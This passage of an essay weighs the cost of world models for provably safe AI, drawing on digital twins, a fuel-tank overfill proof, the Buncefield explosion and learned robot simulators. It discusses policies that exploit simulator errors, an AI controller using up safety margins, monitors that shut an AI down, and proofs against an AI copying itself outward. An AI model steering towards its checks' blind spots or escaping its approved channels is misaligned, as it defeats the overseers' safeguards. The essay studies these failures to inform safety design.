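of the original. In the Nordic factory projects, input data took 31% of the time. Suppose AI did everything else 40 times faster. The project would still take 0.31 + 0.69/40, or 33% of the original time, so it would be about three times faster overall. Making AI faster still would save almost nothing unless it also sped up the collection of data.

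The same limit applied to the F-35 simulator's first major update, which took 15 months to integrate and another year to validate. Even if AI had done the integration overnight, validation alone would have taken twice the six months once planned between software releases.

The remainder is hard to shrink partly because people still have to run physical experiments, such as infusing labelled glucose into volunteers or growing cells in a bioreactor for two weeks. Robots can do some laboratory work, but *An Adaptive Pipeline From Scientific Data to Models* reports that automated laboratories in an earlier DARPA programme could not produce some of the data the programme needed. A team at Duke University collected data at the bench instead.

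AI also doesn't remove the need for sensors and access to data. It can't read a voltage that nobody measures, or settings that a power plant's owner won't disclose. This problem arose when Aygün and colleagues used ERA to recreate eight teams' COVID-19 models from short public descriptions. ERA's versions beat six of the originals. The other two originals had used outside data that ERA did not have.

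AI can make a model faster to build, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the rare events needed to check it. Without help from theory or backups, a 99% annual guarantee would need three hundred years of observation, even for a model that an agent wrote in two minutes. Simulating a blackout a million times can't replace those observations, because every run relies on the model's existing assumptions about relays and inverters.

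Human audit could become the largest cost. The agent wrote about 700 lines of Python to model the welding workshop, and building and checking the model took about eight minutes. An engineer who read 200 lines an hour would need three and a half hours to review it. The *E. coli* model has more than 19,000 parameters. At five minutes each, checking them against their sources would take almost 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. Reviewers could check a sample, but a safety proof might depend on a value they skipped.

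### Errors that AI finds and errors it shares

AI can reduce some of these costs by finding mistakes. Experts had already published a model of the welding workshop, which makes parts for the steel foundations of offshore wind turbines. Three agents, working separately, wrote new models in Python for about $2 each. Their results agreed closely with one another, but all were about 6% slower than the published model. Tracing the difference revealed an error in the published model, which kept the wrong crane busy while workers fitted parts together. After the researchers corrected both the model and the instructions, nine new agent-built models came within 0.4% of the corrected model.

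At $2 a model, almost any project can afford a second opinion. Grid planners could use the same method on their databases. NERC made many of the findings in its 2025 survey by comparing owners' worksheets with the shared model, and agents could do that for every plant each time a setting changed. Planners would still need owners to send the worksheets and an engineer to visit the plants whose paperwork was wrong.

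AI might also choose better experiments by finding the measurement for which rival models' predictions differ most. In the two-machine factory, short, frequent stops and long, rare ones gave the same output, so counting parts for a year would not distinguish the two models. Timing a few of machine B's stops would distinguish them in a day. An agent that simulated both models could propose that test, and the saving would be much larger where each experiment costs thousands of dollars. The evidence that AI can choose better experiments is thinner than the evidence that it can find errors, and someone would still have to run the experiments.

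Agreement between AI-built models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models can share a mistake. Both versions of Claude made the error about the operator's break, and the nine models that doubled demand twice would have agreed with one another. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest asking the agent to list anything ambiguous in a request before it starts, though they did not test this. They also leave validation against the real system to the human modeller. Their agents matched the corrected model of the workshop, but checking that model against a working factory requires a separate measurement.

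## Whether a safety proof needs a model as detailed as a digital twin

Engineers and biologists built most of these models to predict what a system would do. A safety proof only has to rule out certain outcomes, and a much coarser model may be enough for that. If so, the cost of digital twins overstates the cost of guaranteed-safe AI. But it could also understate it, because engineers accept models that are usually right, while a guarantee needs limits that hold even when a capable AI system gains from finding exceptions.

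### When to close the valve on a fuel tank

British guidance on petrol depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, includes a worked example with a very coarse model. A tank 20 metres high holds 10,000 cubic metres, so its floor area is 500 square metres. Fuel arrives by pipeline at any rate up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, or 20 a minute. When a sensor near the top triggers, the flow stops within two minutes. The sensor must therefore trigger at or below

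H − Qt/A = 20 − (20 × 2)/500 = 19.92 metres,

where H is the tank's height, Q is the highest possible inflow, t is the time needed to stop it and A is the floor area.

The proof is short. At most 40 cubic metres can enter after the sensor triggers, which raises the level by at most 8 centimetres, and any fuel that leaves only lowers it. The proof doesn't depend on why the inflow varies, so the tank would not overflow even if a refinery sped up its pumps or another depot shut its valve. Engineers can allow for other uncertainties in the same way, for instance by setting the sensor 3 centimetres lower if it might trigger 3 centimetres too high.

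A digital twin of the same tank might forecast its level hour by hour. It would need the pipeline's delivery schedule and the movements of the lorries that collect the fuel, but neither would strengthen the proof. The coarse model replaces this information with four numbers. Using it also means leaving some of the tank empty as a precaution, but that loss of performance is a separate issue.

### Limits instead of forecasts

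Skalse, a co-author of the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, has argued in forum comments that a model can be coarse, because it has to predict only the variables that matter for the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI system may produce. For example, an engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. Skalse thinks the same could be true of some guarantees about AI, such as a proof that a system will never copy itself to an outside computer.

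Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, adds that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever system they are given. At a fuel depot, they could install a pipe too narrow to carry more than 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so that the pipe itself would limit the flow and operators would not have to follow a rule to do so.

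Road traffic is a harder test because other drivers choose what they do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their rule for following another car assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The car behind might still be accelerating during its reaction time, after which it brakes at a rate that it can always achieve. The gap between them must be at least

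vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

where v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the reaction time, a is the highest acceleration, b is the braking that the car behind can always achieve, and B is the hardest braking possible for the car ahead. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, an a of 2, a b of 5 and a B of 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be 77 metres. The rule needs no theory of why drivers brake. But if the car ahead can actually brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 88 metres, and a proof based on 77 no longer applies.

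An online essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, used these rules to argue that proofs can work for physical systems. It originally stated that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that this held only in an "extremely simplified toy world" that left out, for example, slippery roads and unpredictable pedestrians. The author changed the claim to say that such cars would not *cause* accidents, and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title at the suggestion of another commenter, Tom Dietterich. Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a car would have to recognise every situation that its designers had not foreseen. The narrower claim survives this objection, but it still allows a car to hit a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly.

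### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

A coarse model can still be wrong about the world. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators of major industrial hazards, describes how a petrol tank overflowed at a Hertfordshire depot in December 2005. The tank's level gauge stuck at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. A separate switch should have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was only meant to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and about 25 minutes later the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

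A correctly calculated closing level would not have helped, because no sensor triggered when the petrol reached it. The figure for maximum inflow could also have been wrong. Shortly before the explosion, the flow from one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. If engineers had used 550 for Q in the worked example, a rise to 900 would have spilled about 12 cubic metres of petrol even with a working sensor. The figure has to be based on what the pipeline can physically deliver, which may be far more than it usually delivers.

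Engineers generally deal with such failures by estimating how often they will happen. The guidance gives the example of a small depot where mistakes or gauge faults that could lead to an overfilled tank happen about 0.058 times a year. After allowing for alarms and operators' responses to them, the calculation gives one overflow in about 9,300 years. Multiplying that rate by the chances that nobody notices the leak, that the vapour ignites, and that people are nearby and die gives one accident with two to ten deaths in about two million years. Some inputs are round numbers, such as a 10% chance that the first set of alarms fails to bring the right response. The guidance also notes that both sets of alarms depend on operators, so a single major distraction could defeat both.

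Estimates like these may be enough to decide whether a depot needs another alarm. A guarantee would need an upper limit on each probability, and on the chance that several protections fail together. At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the backup switch wasn't working either.

The four-number model therefore takes almost no work to build, but keeping its assumptions true takes work for as long as the tank is in use. The guidance calls for regular tests of the whole chain from sensor to valve, with a record of every fault. That is much less work than maintaining a twin of the pipeline network, but it requires an organisation that does the tests and acts on the results.

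### Policies that exploit a simulator's errors

Supervisors at Buncefield relied on the alarms to tell them when to stop filling, and sometimes let the fuel rise past the alarm levels when storage space was short. An AI controller could use up the safety margin more consistently. If its developers rewarded it for storing more fuel, it would learn to fill the tank to 19.92 metres every time. If the valve then took three minutes to stop the flow instead of two, every delivery at the full rate would spill 20 cubic metres. An operator who normally stopped a metre lower might never discover the error.

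Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, documented a related problem in robotics. The simulator is a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot called ANYmal D will move. Developers use it to train a policy, the program that controls the robot's joints, without a physics simulator or a real robot. Singh trained policies inside several such networks and then ran them in a separate physics model. In that model, the policies from every network Singh had trained from scratch fell or stood still. The simulator's original developers released 200 seconds of recorded walking with no falls, so a network trained only on that recording has no falls to learn from.

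The failures are evidence that two models disagree, since Singh built the physics model by hand and used no real robot. Some policies may also have failed because the network was inaccurate everywhere, rather than because training had led them to where it was least accurate. Even so, ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught the problem. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the original developers' released simulator on new data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's movements better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed.

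The simulator's estimate of its uncertainty was no safer to rely on. It identified the worst predictions well, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with about 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A developer who used that range as a sound over-approximation would have had a proof that was false most of the time.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot simulators, explains why passive tests miss such errors. A policy trained inside a model optimises against the model's own predictions, so training can reveal mistakes that a comparison with recorded data does not. The survey recommends checking whether a policy can exploit impossible contacts or flaws in the reward. A safety proof depends most on the model being right about failures, and *WorldFailBench* (2026) found substantial gaps in how well seven world models reproduced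 the ways robot policies fail.

Developers can search for these errors deliberately. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) treats training as a game in which an opposing policy looks for places where the simulator is wrong, and the simulator improves there. This reduced errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible performance in the real test environment. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the remaining error, and an AI system might find errors that a weaker opponent missed during training.

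A sound over-approximation offers much better protection. If the model allows everything that can happen, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality, however heavily it was optimised. The policy can benefit from errors in the model only where the model's limits are false. An engineer can inspect the four numbers for the fuel tank much more thoroughly than the 1.4 million parameters in one of Singh's networks.

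Skalse has also considered models that are slightly wrong. In one example, a network learns the rules of chess, and developers use statistics to put an upper bound on the share of positions it gets wrong. They then prove that, under the learned rules, a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Suppose the rules are wrong in one position in a million. A game that passes through 80 random positions has less than a 0.01% chance of reaching an error, but a program that steered towards errors might reach one in every game. Skalse acknowledges that the program might target the model's errors, but still expects the guarantee to be much stronger than one based on people trying to beat the program.

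Skalse would add a monitor like the one in ARIA's plan, and have it disable the AI system when events contradict the model. Something similar might have prevented the Buncefield explosion. Later versions of the gauge software could sound an alarm when the reading stayed still while fuel was arriving. Such an alarm would have given staff about two and a half hours to respond. A monitor is much less useful when the first sign of an error is the harm itself, such as an outbreak of a new disease.

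### Viruses, brains and DNA synthesisers

Andrew Dickson, who used cell simulations to argue against physical safety proofs, was responding partly to a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says the aim is to make harm impossible "according to the laws of physics". One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything dangerous.

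Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and a human body for years. Dickson contrasts this with the 2022 simulation of a single minimal cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The 2026 simulation needed 2–3 GPU-hours per simulated minute. At that rate, 36 trillion cells would take roughly 90 trillion GPU-hours per simulated minute, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one.

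Measuring the body's starting state would be another obstacle. Dickson describes a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and a map of its structure would still not show how a person would respond to a misleading message.

One reply to Dickson is that this argument attacks a more ambitious proposal than Tegmark and Omohundro's. They suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without a model of the body. This is a good answer to Dickson's estimate of the difficulty, but it gives up some of the protection, because a newly designed virus would not be on the list.

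Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues more broadly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving safety relative to a world model leaves the problem unsolved. The developer has "just moved it around a bit", since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers formally verified some properties of the software that landed it on Mars, but one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission to software.

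Moving a problem can still be worthwhile. In the fuel tank example, it replaces a question about every possible output of a neural network with four measurements and a set of equipment tests. But for an AI system that designs new DNA, it leads to questions about human biology that nobody can answer yet. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is much stronger for the DNA system because there is no inexpensive way to check the model.

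### Which AI systems can use a coarse model

The amount of detail a model needs depends on how hard it is to distinguish safe actions from harmful ones. A verifier can approve an action only if every outcome the model allows for it is acceptable. If the model allows the same outcomes for a harmless action and a harmful one, the verifier has to reject both. For the fuel tank, the level and the greatest possible inflow are enough to tell safe actions from harmful ones.

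Computer code can be much harder to judge. A critic in a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives the example of an AI system whose code might contain a zero-day, a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about. A cautious model that couldn't distinguish such a flaw from safe code would have to reject all code. The critic thinks a model that could distinguish them would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system. Skalse replies that a specification can often leave out most of the world, and that the model has to cover a narrow subject in depth. But one of Skalse's examples is a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The diabetes simulator covers only a small part of the body and still needed special tracer studies, so such a model could be very expensive.

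Proving a controller with one physical task safe probably requires a model that costs less than a digital twin, if a few measurable quantities determine safety and the equipment sets firm limits on them. Tanks and fenced robots fit this description. An insulin pump fits it less well, because patients differ so much that its model needs measurements of the person using it. Power grids are in between, since even a coarse model of a grid depends on inspecting its relays.

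General-purpose AI systems can have some narrow guarantees too. A proof that a system never copies itself or communicates outside an approved channel needs a model of the computers and their connections, but not of the wider world. Such a proof doesn't cover the effects of messages sent through the approved channel. Similarly, a program's author can design it to be easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends, and prove that it is free of a certain kind of bug. But proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug on other people's servers requires a description of those servers.

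A guarantee about everything such a system does would probably cost far more than the twins suggest. The same assistant might reschedule maintenance at a chemical plant and advise patients. Each task needs its own limits, and people may react to the assistant's advice in ways that engineers can't physically limit, as they can limit a flow by fitting a narrower pipe. None of the seven cases had to cover such a wide range of actions.

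A system with a narrow guarantee can also gain wider powers later. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can turn an advisory tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries the tool for the next action and carries it out. If the proof assumed that a person would review each suggestion, it would no longer apply once the tool controlled a robot directly. The developer would have to prevent that connection or build a model of what the robot could do.
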